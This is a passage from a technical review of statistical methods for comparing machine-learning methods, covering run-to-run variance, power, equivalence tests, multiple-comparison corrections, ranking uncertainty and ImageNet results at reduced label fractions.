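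Du applied the protocol, with three seeds, to the four changes in image training described earlier and to two similar changes in classifying news headlines. The interval excluded zero in five of the six comparisons, but the p-value was never below 0.24, so the protocol accepted none of the changes. Du presents this as deliberate caution, but with three seeds the protocol has to reject every improvement, so these rejections are not evidence about whether the six changes help. Welch's test gave p = 0.003 for one of the text comparisons. Du treats this as overoptimistic, though the improvement may well be real.

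Du expects the protocol to detect moderate improvements with five or more seeds. But the smallest possible p-value with five pairs is 0.063, so the protocol needs at least six.

The experiment's control is also uninformative. Du checked for false alarms by comparing the baseline with an identical copy under the same seeds, so every difference in score was zero. Giving the copies different seeds would have shown how often chance alone produces an apparent improvement under this protocol.

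### Testing two trained models on the test images

Many papers train each method once and then test whether the two models perform differently on the test images. One common procedure, the paired bootstrap, resamples the images and recalculates the performance gap each time. This is enough to choose between two trained models but not between two methods, because it ignores the variation between training runs.

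The invented scores for method A show how large the error can be. Its runs on subsets 1 and 2 differ by 1.2 points, or 600 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Suppose that exactly one of two such models is right on 20% of the images. The test-image noise in the gap is then √(0.2/50,000), or 0.2 points, so a gap above 0.4 points would be significant in a test that accounts only for this noise. With a run-to-run SD of 0.79, two runs of A differ by more than that about 73% of the time, so the test would usually show a significant difference between two runs of the same method.

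Bosma and colleagues measured how often a significance test wrongly finds a difference between retrained copies of the same method. They retrained published methods for detecting pancreatic cancer, prostate cancer and malignant lung nodules on medical scans, seven or ten times each on the same data. Each trained model was an ensemble of 5 to 20 networks that pool their predictions. A paired bootstrap on the test patients found a significant difference between copies in 26 of 174 comparisons, or 15%, when the expected rate was 5%. For the individual networks inside the ensembles, the rate was 16%. The 15% is a rough estimate because the 174 comparisons reuse only 24 trained ensembles, but Reimers and Gurevych found the same problem with far more models on text.

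Adding runs does not help if the analysis still resamples only the images. Knopov and Shvai simulated this with a large run-to-run SD, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, whether each method had two runs or twelve.

The problem is smaller when labels are plentiful. In Jordan's experiments, models trained on many labels with different seeds differed mainly by chance on the particular test images, and a test on the images accounts for that. With few labels, the models themselves differ in quality, and the test counts those differences as differences between methods.

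### How often one method wins

Bouthillier and colleagues propose judging a method by how often it wins. Their measure, P(A > B), is the probability that a run of A scores higher than a run of B. Two equally good methods have a probability of 0.5. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both methods k times, pairing the runs by data split and, where possible, by other sources of variation.
2. Calculate the share of pairs that A wins.
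3. Resample the pairs with replacement to get a 95% bootstrap interval for that share.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The lower end of the interval guards against differences due to chance, and the upper end excludes improvements too small to matter. The threshold of 0.75 was chosen because it separated random fluctuations from typical published improvements on the five tasks studied.

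They tested the rule on simulated comparisons with 50 runs per method, using the variances they had measured. The table gives approximate rates of false alarms (accepting A when it is no better than B) and misses (failing to accept A when it truly wins more than 75% of the time).

| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | 10% | 75% |
| Require the gap between the means to match a typical published gain | under 5% | 90% |
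| Require P(A > B) to pass the 0.75 rule | 5% | 30% |

Comparing means did badly because the threshold was about two standard deviations of a single run, which is far stricter than necessary when each mean averages 50 runs.

If the runs are independent and normally distributed with equal SDs, a winning probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 SD. The required gap therefore grows with the noise, from about 0.1 points for a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet to about 3.2 points for FixMatch with 40 labels on CIFAR-10. This makes the rule easy to apply to different benchmarks, but a gain of 0.1 points can pass it and still be too small to justify a method that needs more compute. The probability also depends on how the runs are paired. If both methods are trained on the same labelled subsets, the variation between subsets cancels and A wins more consistently.

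The rule needs many runs. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29, which gives a 5% chance of missing a method whose true probability of winning a pair is 0.75. Detecting a probability of 0.6 would take about 180. Three runs are too few for the rule to work. If A wins all three pairs, every resample also consists of wins, so the interval is the single value 1.0 and A passes. When two methods are equally good, one of them wins all three pairs a quarter of the time.

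### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed follows from the SE of the difference. With n independent runs per method and the same SD for both, the SE is SD·√(2/n). A gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.96 SEs. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% power, the true gap must be larger by another 0.84 SEs, or 2.8 in total:

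gap = 2.8 · SD · √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 16 · SD² / gap²

The table gives the number of runs per method, rounded up.

| SD of one run | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | under 3 | under 3 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | under 3 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 11 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 256 | 64 | 16 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. With an SD of 0.8, like those of A and B, detecting a gap of half a point takes about 40 runs per method. With FixMatch's SD of 3.35 at 40 labels, it would take about 720. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, detecting a gap of half an SD took more than 50 runs and detecting a gap of one SD took close to 20, which roughly agrees with the formula's 64 and 16.

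The smallest entries are too optimistic because the formula treats the SD as known. With an SD of 0.2 points and a gap of 0.5 points, a t-test on three runs per method has about a 64% chance of finding a significant difference. At least four runs per method are needed to exceed 80%.

For paired runs, Krishnamachari gives the number of pairs as n ≈ 8·SD_d²/gap², where SD_d is the SD of the differences. If the two methods have equal SDs and correlation r, this becomes 16·(1 − r)·SD²/gap², so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs. In the earlier example with a subset SD of 2 points and a training SD of 1 point, detecting a one-point gap takes 80 independent runs per method but 16 pairs.

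Choosing the number of runs requires an estimate of the SD before the experiment starts, and a small pilot gives a poor one. A's three runs are compatible with a true SD from 0.4 to 5.0 points, so detecting a half-point gap could take anywhere from 11 to 1,600 runs.

Too few runs also distort significant results. Suppose B's true lead is 0.5 points, the SD is 0.8 and each method has three independent runs. A t-test then has about a 9% chance of finding a significant difference. The observed gap usually has to be around 1.8 points to be significant, so a paper that reports a significant lead will probably overstate it several times over.

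### No difference shown, or shown to be equivalent

Papers often conclude that two methods perform equally well because a test found no significant difference. With three runs per method, a test will often miss a difference of one or two points, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the methods are alike. Showing that they perform equally well requires an interval for the difference that excludes every value large enough to matter.

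An equivalence test requires a margin, the smallest difference that would change a practical decision, and the researcher has to choose it before seeing the results. The standard procedure is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for whether the difference is above the negative margin and one for whether it is below the positive margin. The methods count as equivalent if both tests are significant. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins. Krishnamachari uses the 95% interval instead, which is slightly stricter.

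With a margin of one point, the unpaired scores of A and B are inconclusive, because the 90% interval for B's lead runs from −0.4 to +2.5 points, which includes zero and extends beyond the margin. The paired interval, 0.84 to 1.23 points, shows that B is better but also crosses the one-point margin. With a margin of 1.5 points, the paired scores would show that B is better and that the two methods are equivalent for practical purposes.

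Knopov and Shvai applied the paired version of the test to two published collections of trained models. One contains small CIFAR-10 networks, and the other contains copies of the language model BERT, pre-trained with different seeds and fine-tuned on text tasks. Four of their comparisons together cover all the possible outcomes. The differences and intervals are in percentage points of accuracy.

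| Comparison | Pairs | Difference | 90% interval | Difference shown? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two optimisers | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to +0.77 | No | Yes |
| Text task MNLI, two learning rates | 25 | +0.40 | +0.28 to +0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Text task SST-2, two learning rates | 25 | +0.84 | +0.67 to +1.01 | Yes | No |
| Text task RTE, two lengths of pre-training | 5 | +4.04 | −1.34 to +9.43 | No | No |

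A paper that reported only "no significant difference" would describe the CIFAR-10 and RTE results identically, although the CIFAR-10 result shows near-equality and the RTE result is consistent with a gap of nine points. A study with fewer runs would usually have missed the equivalence on CIFAR-10. Knopov and Shvai tested every possible set of three pairs from the ten, and only 3% showed equivalence.

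Showing equivalence takes about as many runs as detecting a gap the size of the margin. For 80% power when the methods are exactly equal, their formula gives

n ≈ 17 · SD² / margin²

The number of runs needed to show that two methods are equivalent grows quickly if the methods differ slightly. Knopov and Shvai's main example is an earlier study by Knopov that compared two training methods on CIFAR-10, with two runs each. It used AUROC to measure how well the networks told CIFAR-10 images from images of other datasets. The methods differed by 0.006, and the test could not show equivalence within a margin of 0.01. Given the spread between runs, an experiment of that size had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence even if the methods were identical. It would have needed 12 runs per method, or 42 if the true difference was the 0.006 observed. Knopov and Shvai treat the 12 as an order-of-magnitude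 estimate because they calculated it from the standard deviation of only two runs per method.

They recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, then a fresh experiment of the size the formula gives, with at least five runs per method even if the formula gives fewer. They tested this plan on the 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks, which differ only in their seed. Pilots of five runs per method led to experiments with 60% to 66% power instead of the intended 80%, because a small pilot underestimates the SD more often than it overestimates it. It also usually misses the few seeds that train badly. Replacing the pilot's SD with a cautious upper estimate raised the power to between 78% and 80%, but required about 50% more runs. The same correction makes sense when planning to detect a difference.

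Rare failures can also make an equivalence test pass when it should not. If one method collapses in a small share of runs, five runs will often include no collapse, and the two methods will look equivalent although their true averages differ by more than the margin. Knopov and Shvai advise looking at the individual scores and reporting the failure rate separately. This is a realistic risk with very few labels, as FixMatch's results with one label per class showed.

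Some claims need only one side of the margin. A researcher proposing a method that needs fewer resources may want to show only that it is at most one point worse than the standard one. A non-inferiority test supports this claim if the lower end of the interval for the new method's lead is above −1.

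## Ranking many methods and testing a change of rank

A ranking of ten methods orders all 45 pairs. If the ten methods were equally good and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs (45 × 0.05 = 2.25) would differ significantly by chance, on average. The probability of at least one false difference would be about 60%.

Ranks are also less certain than means when the methods' true accuracies differ. Suppose the true accuracies of ten methods are spaced 0.2 points apart, from 70.0% to 71.8%, and each measured mean has an SE of 0.3 points. A reader then knows each mean to within about 0.6 points. But the measured gap between two methods with neighbouring true accuracies has an SE of 0.42 points, about twice the true gap, so the two come out in the wrong order 32% of the time. On average, about three of the nine neighbouring pairs will be reversed.

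### Holm's correction

A correction for multiple comparisons limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of finding even one false difference in a whole set of tests. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, m. Holm's correction gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until the last is compared with 0.05.
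3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That test and all later ones count as not significant.

The table applies this to four tests.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | No |
| 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | No, because the procedure has stopped |

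To see why this works, suppose m₀ of the m tests compare methods that are equally good. Before the procedure reaches any of these, it can declare at most m − m₀ other tests significant, so the threshold is still no higher than 0.05/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ p-values falls below 0.05/m₀ is at most 5%.

With 45 pairs of methods, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0011 to count as significant. An unpaired permutation test needs at least seven runs per method to produce a p-value that small, and a sign-flip test needs at least eleven pairs of runs. Researchers can reduce the number of tests by choosing the comparisons that matter in advance. Comparing one new method with nine others takes nine tests, which raises the first threshold to 0.0056. For comparisons of all pairs, *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008)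 describes more powerful corrections that use the logical relations between pairs. If methods A and B differ, no third method can be equal to both, so at most 36 of the other 44 pairs can still be equal.

Corrections for multiple comparisons become very strict as the number of methods grows. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that the choice of a winner in competitions with hundreds of entrants is partly arbitrary, because another test set might have changed the order.

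### Correlations between two rankings

Researchers often compare the ranking at one label fraction with the ranking at another by calculating a rank correlation. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is fully reversed. Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between each method's two ranks. For n methods without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's correlation counts pairs of methods. If D of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs change order, it is

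τ = 1 − 2D / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose the only change in a ranking of five methods is that two neighbours swap places. Those two methods each have a rank difference of d = 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. One of the ten pairs changes order, so τ = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The two coefficients are on different scales, so a τ of 0.8 does not mean less agreement than a ρ of 0.9.

In the ImageNet table with MULAN, three of the 21 pairs change order between 10% and 1% of the labels, which gives ρ = 0.86 and τ = 0.71. Neither coefficient shows whether these changes are real or come from methods that were nearly tied from the start.

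Near-ties can lower a rank correlation even when the methods have not changed. If ten methods were 0.2 points apart, two runs of the same experiment at the same label fraction would produce rankings with an expected τ of only about 0.66. If the methods were one point apart, the expected τ would be 0.99. A τ of 0.66 between the rankings at 100% and 1% of the labels is therefore weak evidence of reordering, unless rankings from repeated runs at the same fraction agree much better.

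The same pattern appears in language tasks. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) kept the outputs of trained models fixed and changed only the scoring. When they scored 16 translation systems with a different measure, 10 of the 120 pairs changed order, giving a τ of 0.83. They also used corrected labels to rescore 45 systems that identify relations between people and organisations in text, and 88 of the 990 pairs changed order. Of these 88 pairs, 40 were within half a point of each other. For all 88, the interval for the difference in score included zero under at least one set of labels.

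### Rank intervals and tiers

A rank interval gives the range of places that a method could plausibly hold. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build one by testing the method against each of the others, with Holm's correction, and counting the significant differences. The method's best rank is one plus the number of methods that are significantly better, and its worst rank is the total number of methods minus the number that are significantly worse. If two of ten methods are significantly better than B and five are significantly worse, B's rank is between 3 and 5.

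Ranking the methods in every bootstrap resample can also produce rank intervals. This works badly when methods are tied, because the bootstrap treats a chance difference between two equal methods as real. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but 66% of the time with them. Intervals from the counting method contained the true ranks 98% of the time with ties.

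Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *SOTA or Luck?* by drawing fewer examples than the benchmark contains, so that chance can reorder tied methods. They applied the procedure to 173 language models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, with 5,000 draws of 268 tasks each. Two models tied for first place with 79.2%. Each had an 80% rank interval of 1 to 6 and ranked first in about 30% of the draws, compared with 26% for the third-placed model.

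Xu and colleagues also group models into tiers. The top tier starts with the leading model and adds the next-ranked model as long as all the rank intervals in the tier share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 models. Models in the same tier may still differ in quality, but the data are insufficient to order them. Tiers also require an arbitrary cutoff, because model A can be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even when A is clearly better than C.

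The top score in a ranking also tends to be too high, because the winner is usually both good and lucky. Xu and colleagues estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% was inflated by 0.9 points, more than the median gain of 0.8 points for each new record in 2025. In a vision table of ten equally good methods, each with a mean whose SE was 0.3 points, the highest mean would be 0.46 points too high on average.

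Xu and colleagues resample test tasks, so their intervals leave out the variation between training runs and labelled subsets. For vision methods at 1% of the labels, counting the results of paired tests on shared labelled subsets gives safer rank intervals than bootstrapping over three or five runs. With so few runs, though, the intervals will often include most of the ranks in the table.

Readers also need to know whether intervals are valid for one method at a time or for all methods together, a distinction that *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains. Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals are valid for one method at a time, so they suit a reader who chose a method before seeing the ranking, but not one who picks the most promising method afterwards.

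### Average ranks over several datasets

Many papers test methods on several datasets and then average the ranks. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended this approach because accuracies on different datasets may not be comparable, and one extreme result can dominate their average. The Friedman test then checks whether all the methods could be equally good. For k methods with average ranks R_j over N datasets, its statistic is

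χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [ΣR_j² − k(k + 1)²/4]

which researchers compare with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

If the Friedman test finds a difference, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs responsible. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where q is 2.73 for five methods and 3.16 for ten, at the 5% level. A critical-difference diagram places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those that do not differ significantly with a bar. The table gives the critical difference in ranks.

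| Methods | Largest possible difference | 3 datasets | 5 datasets | 10 datasets | 30 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

The sample size is the number of datasets, so extra training runs on each dataset do not lower the threshold. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers typically use three to five datasets, which gives these tests very little power. With three datasets and five methods, the test can separate two methods only if one ranks first and the other last almost every time. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmarking tool for networks that learn from graphs, warns that even ten datasets are rarely enough to confirm a small gap.

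A more serious objection is that the result of comparing two methods depends on which other methods are in the table. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, constructed a case with 20 datasets. Method A scores 50% and method B 80% on ten of them, and the scores are swapped on the other ten. Compared on their own, A and B are equal. With three more methods in the table, their average ranks differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the test finds B significantly better. In another of their examples, adding three much stronger methods to the table cuts the test's chance of detecting a real difference between A and B from 94% to about 5%.

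Changing which methods are compared can also change their ranking in published results. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, reanalysed time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. When one weaker competitor was replaced with another, DrCIF overtook InceptionTime and the difference between them became significant. Adding weakened versions of one's own method can also improve its average rank.

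Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of methods separately with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between methods A and B, then compares the sum of the ranks where A wins with the sum where B wins. Adding or removing other methods does not change the pair's p-value, but it can change whether the difference counts as significant, because the thresholds in Holm's correction for multiple comparisons depend on all the p-values in the set. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore prefer a grid that reports every pair separately and orders the methods by a score that does not depend on the other methods.

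Average ranks also ignore the size of a gap, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 10. A method that wins narrowly on most datasets and fails badly on a few can still come first. Averaging a method's ranks over 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels is therefore a poor way to summarise scarce-label results. It also hides the reversals that the experiment was meant to find, and the three results come from the same images, whereas the Friedman test assumes independent datasets.

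### A reversal is a difference of differences

Suppose method B leads method A by 0.4 points with all the labels, with an SE of 0.15, and trails by 1.5 points with 1% of them, with an SE of 1.0. A paper might report that the ranking reverses. That involves a claim about the change in the gap, which is 0.4 − (−1.5) = 1.9 points. If the two gaps come from independent runs, the SE of the change is

√(0.15² + 1.0²) = 1.01

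The table uses the normal approximation, which treats the SEs as known exactly.

| Claim | Estimate (points) | SE | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better with 100% of the labels | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.008 |
| A is better with 1% of the labels | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 0.13 |
| The gap changed | 1.9 | 1.01 | −0.1 to 3.9 | 0.06 |

The change is not significant at the 5% level even under this generous approximation. With three runs per method at each label fraction, a t-test would give p = 0.13. A's lead with 1% of the labels is also unproven, so the data support only the claim that B is better with all the labels.

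A gap between methods that is significant at one label fraction and not at another may not have changed, though readers often take this pattern as evidence that it did. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) illustrates this with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which correspond to results 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the results come from two experiments of the same size, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error, which gives p = 0.28.

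Showing a reversal requires a significant lead for B at one label fraction and a significant lead for A at the other. A significant change in the gap is not enough, because B's lead could shrink from 3 points to 1 without A getting ahead. If both leads are significant at the 5% level and the runs are independent, the change in the gap is always significant too.

A change in the gap between two methods takes many runs to detect because it combines the noise of four means. If every run has the same SD and each method has n runs at each fraction, the SE of the change is 2·SD/√n, compared with 1.4·SD/√n for a single gap. Detecting a change with 80% power takes about 32·SD²/change² runs per method at each fraction. This is twice as many as for a single gap of the same size, and the experiment needs them at two fractions instead of one.

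Extra runs help most where the noise is largest. In the example, removing all uncertainty at 100% of labels would lower the SE of the change only from 1.01 to 1.00. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 1.5-point lead for A at 1% of labels, the researcher would need about 3.5 times as many runs at that fraction. If the same pre-trained networks are used at both label fractions, part of their variation cancels. The researcher can use this by calculating the change in the gap separately for each pair of pre-training runs and then averaging.

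Lu and colleagues found that differences of differences were the noisiest comparisons in their audit. They sorted 15 comparisons on language tasks into four levels, according to whether the randomness came from scoring, from producing the output, from training, or from a difference of differences. The median SD rose with each level. Spearman's correlation between level and SD was 0.66 across all 15 comparisons, but several overlapped. The strictest removal of overlaps left six comparisons and a correlation of 0.36, below the criterion of 0.5 they had set in advance. The empirical evidence for this ordering is therefore weak, although the way variances add also suggests it. Under their cautious rule, one difference of differences needed eight seeds to settle its sign.

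The same check applies to the three pairs that change order in the ImageNet table. Each cell is a single score, so the table below gives the largest single-run SD at which each claim would reach the 5% level, assuming independent runs with equal SDs.

| Pair | Gap at 10% | Gap at 1% | Change | SD needed to show a change | SD needed to show a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLIC v2 minus C-BYOL | +1.9 | −2.5 | 4.4 | below 1.1 | below 0.7 |
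| DINO minus BYOL | +0.2 | −4.1 | 4.3 | below 1.1 | below 0.07 |
| MULAN minus C-BYOL | +2.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 | below 0.6 | below 0.07 |

Only the swap between ReLIC v2 and C-BYOL could plausibly count as a reversal. An SD of 0.07 would be smaller than the one Picard measured by repeating only the fine-tuning with all of ImageNet's labels. DINO appears to lose more than BYOL when labels are scarce, but the two may be equal with 10% of the labels. All three pairs were also picked out from 21, and a Holm correction would lower the largest SD at which a 4.4-point change could be shown from 1.1 to about 0.7.

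### Area under the label curve

Some studies avoid choosing a single label fraction by averaging accuracy over a range of them. The area under the label curve is the area below a plot of accuracy against the number of labels, usually divided by the width of the range to put it on the same scale as accuracy. It uses all the measurements and gives one number per method, which makes the methods easy to rank.

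The result depends on how the horizontal axis is drawn. The two invented methods whose curves cross at about 8% of ImageNet's labels have these accuracies. The areas come from joining the three points with straight lines.

| | 1% | 10% | 100% | Area, logarithmic axis | Area, linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46.7 | 69.5 | 76.7 | 65.6 | 71.7 |
| B | 37.9 | 70.1 | 80.3 | 64.6 | 73.3 |

A has the larger area under its curve on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 1% to 10% counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%. B has the larger area on a linear axis, where the range from 10% to 100% makes up 91% of the width. Neither area shows that the curves cross, or that A is 9 points better at 1%.

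AlOtaibi, Eltahir and AlSubaie (2026) report both the area and the results at each number of labels in *When Does Small Data Work?*. They classified the state of crowds from tables of movement data, as a step towards safety monitoring for the pilgrimage to Mecca. Their tasks included predicting crowd density and recognising the type of flow, such as a bottleneck. They compared TabPFN-3, a network pre-trained on synthetic tables, with conventional methods on the same 20 data splits. For the smallest label counts, they preregistered a comparison with a tuned version of CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table gives p-values after Holm's correction and macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that penalises both missed and false detections.

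| Task | Labels | TabPFN-3 | Tuned CatBoost | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 16 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.020 |
| Density | 64 | 0.648 | 0.615 | 0.001 |
| Density | 256 | 0.665 | 0.637 | below 0.001 |
| Flow type | 16 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.234 |
| Flow type | 64 | 0.671 | 0.661 | 0.312 |
| Flow type | 256 | 0.719 | 0.708 | 0.065 |

Registering the comparisons in advance is a strength because it stopped the researchers from picking the label counts that suited one method. The p-values may still be somewhat too small because the 20 splits draw on the same data, and Demšar warns that repeated samples from one dataset are usually related. Some printed differences also do not match the columns. For flow type with 16 labels, the columns differ by 0.028 but the printed difference is 0.012.

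On flow type, TabPFN-3 had the highest area over the low label counts, at 0.681, but its lead over the best tuned conventional method was not significant. It was behind CatBoost with 16 labels, and with the full data it trailed by a significant 0.022. Someone choosing by area would therefore pick TabPFN-3, even though it was the weaker method at both ends of the range.

AlOtaibi and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses in favour of conventional methods as the number of labels grows. But TabPFN-3's significant wins over CatBoost with few labels are on density, and its significant loss with the full data is on flow type, so neither task has significant results in both directions. Each test also compares the methods at a single label count. Testing whether the gap between the methods changes from 16 labels to the full data, using the 20 shared splits, would address the claim directly.

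## Image benchmarks from 100% to 1% of the labels

Few researchers have tested the same image methods at several label fractions, and fewer have repeated the runs often enough to measure how much the results vary between runs. Most of the direct evidence concerns pre-trained networks, because pre-training is the usual way to cope with scarce labels.

### Twenty-six pre-trained networks on ImageNet

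Marks and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They took 26 networks that other groups had pre-trained on ImageNet without labels (17 ResNet-50s and nine ViT-B/16 vision transformers) and fine-tuned each on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels. Using all the labels, they also tested the frozen features with a linear classifier and with a nearest-neighbour probe, which classifies a test image by its 20 most similar training images.

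They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between every pair of these five tests. Fine-tuning on 10% of the labels agreed best with the others, averaging a correlation of 0.91, and full fine-tuning agreed worst, averaging 0.79. These averages include each test's perfect correlation with itself, and without it they are 0.89 and 0.74.

These averages don't show how well the rankings at 100% and 1% of the labels agree, which is the comparison that matters most when labels are scarce. The accuracies in the paper's results table give a correlation of only 0.63 between the two rankings. Marks and colleagues also repeated the 10% and 1% experiments with a batch-normalisation layer before the classifier. This layer rescales each feature to a common mean and spread, and adding it changed the results considerably.

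| Fine-tuning at 10% and 1% | 100% against 10% | 10% against 1% | 100% against 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| With the extra layer | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

With all the labels, a linear probe predicts how methods rank with 1% of the labels better than full fine-tuning does. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.83 with the standard 1% ranking and 0.95 with the ranking that uses the extra layer. This is plausibly because neither a probe nor a short fine-tuning on 13 images per class can change the features much, so networks whose features are already useful do well on both. Long fine-tuning on 1.28 million labels can rebuild poor features.

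Marks and colleagues also tested whether ImageNet rankings carry over to other, often smaller, datasets. They fine-tuned the same networks on eleven of these and found that the 10% ranking on ImageNet best predicted the resulting order. They suggest that the number of weight updates when training on a small dataset is closer to that in the 10% and 1% experiments than in full fine-tuning. Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020) had similarly found in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* that accuracy on ImageNet correlated highly with accuracy on other datasets when those had many labels, but less so when they had few.

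### Transformers against ResNets

Most of the reordering in the 26-network comparison is between transformers and ResNet-50s. With all the labels, the transformer was ahead in 152 of the 153 pairs of a transformer and a ResNet-50. With 1% of the labels, it was ahead in 100 pairs, or 122 with the extra layer. The order changed less within each architecture. The correlation between results at 100% and 1% of the labels was 0.75 among the ResNets, or 0.95 with the extra layer, and 0.87 among the transformers, or 0.88 with the extra layer.

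The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent for some of the networks.

| Network | 100% | 10% | 1% | 1%, extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT v2, transformer | 84.8 | 80.5 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| EVA, transformer | 82.1 | 71.6 | 41.1 | 52.5 |
| DINO, transformer | 81.3 | 75.4 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| MoCo v3, transformer | 80.8 | 74.4 | 34.6 | 66.0 |
| MAE, transformer | 79.3 | 68.0 | 42.4 | 54.2 |
| PixMIM, transformer | 79.2 | 63.3 | 25.9 | 44.3 |
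| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 51.3 | 59.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 45.2 | 55.5 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 68.2 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| SimSiam, ResNet-50 | 74.3 | 53.7 | 8.5 | 40.2 |

DINO and MoCo v3, which learn by matching different views of the same image, come with both a transformer and a ResNet, so they allow a cleaner comparison of the two architectures. DINO's transformer leads its ResNet by 5.3 points with all the labels and by 20.4 with 1%. MoCo v3's transformer leads by 4.6 points with all the labels but trails by 16.7 with 1%. This reversal came from the fine-tuning recipe, since with the extra layer the transformer leads by 6.9 points at 1%. SimSiam gains even more from the layer, 31.7 points at 1%.

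Marks and colleagues found that the extra layer matters for networks whose features differ widely in scale, and mainly when training is short. With 1% of the labels, they trained for 30 epochs, or roughly 1,500 to 3,000 weight updates depending on which of the paper's two batch sizes applies, compared with about 500,000 for full fine-tuning. They also gave every network the same typical settings, which puts networks that need unusual settings at a disadvantage at 1%.

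Other reversals remain with the extra layer. With all the labels, PixMIM and MAE, which both reconstruct hidden pixels, are about 3 points ahead of the MoCo v3 ResNet. With 1% of the labels and the extra layer, they trail it by 14.8 and 4.9 points. EVA, which also learns from partly hidden images, goes from 5.9 points ahead of the ResNet to 6.6 behind. Each network was pre-trained only once, and pre-training can add 2 or 3 points of noise, as it did for I-JEPA. But three separately pre-trained networks all go from ahead of the same ResNet to behind it, so chance variation in pre-training is an unlikely explanation.

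Some methods that learn from hidden regions avoid this collapse. BEiT v2, which predicts learned visual tokens instead of pixels, stays near the top at every label fraction, and so does MILAN, whose targets come from a model trained with language.

Marks and colleagues conclude that image-reconstructing and view-matching methods differ in linear-probe accuracy mostly because of their architectures. This conclusion does not extend to 1% of the labels, where the DINO and MAE transformers differ by 23.2 points, or 15.0 with the extra layer, despite having the same architecture. With full fine-tuning, they differ by 2.0 points.

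DINO and BYOL swap places here as they did in the ImageNet table with MULAN, although the fine-tuning recipe is different. DINO again leads by 0.2 points with 10% of the labels, and it trails by 4.8 points with 1%, compared with 4.1 in the earlier table. This is good evidence that DINO's ResNet loses more accuracy than BYOL's under standard fine-tuning when labels are cut from 10% to 1%. With the extra layer, however, DINO trails by only 0.8 points at 1%, so most of the deficit depends on how the networks are fine-tuned.

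### Three repeated runs

To estimate the noise, Marks and colleagues picked one network at random for each test and dataset and ran it three times. The table gives the ImageNet fine-tuning results.

| Label fraction | Network | Three runs (%) | Printed SD | SD dividing by k − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | DINO, ResNet-50 | 76.00, 76.01, 76.27 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 10% | MILAN, transformer | 78.92, 78.91, 78.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
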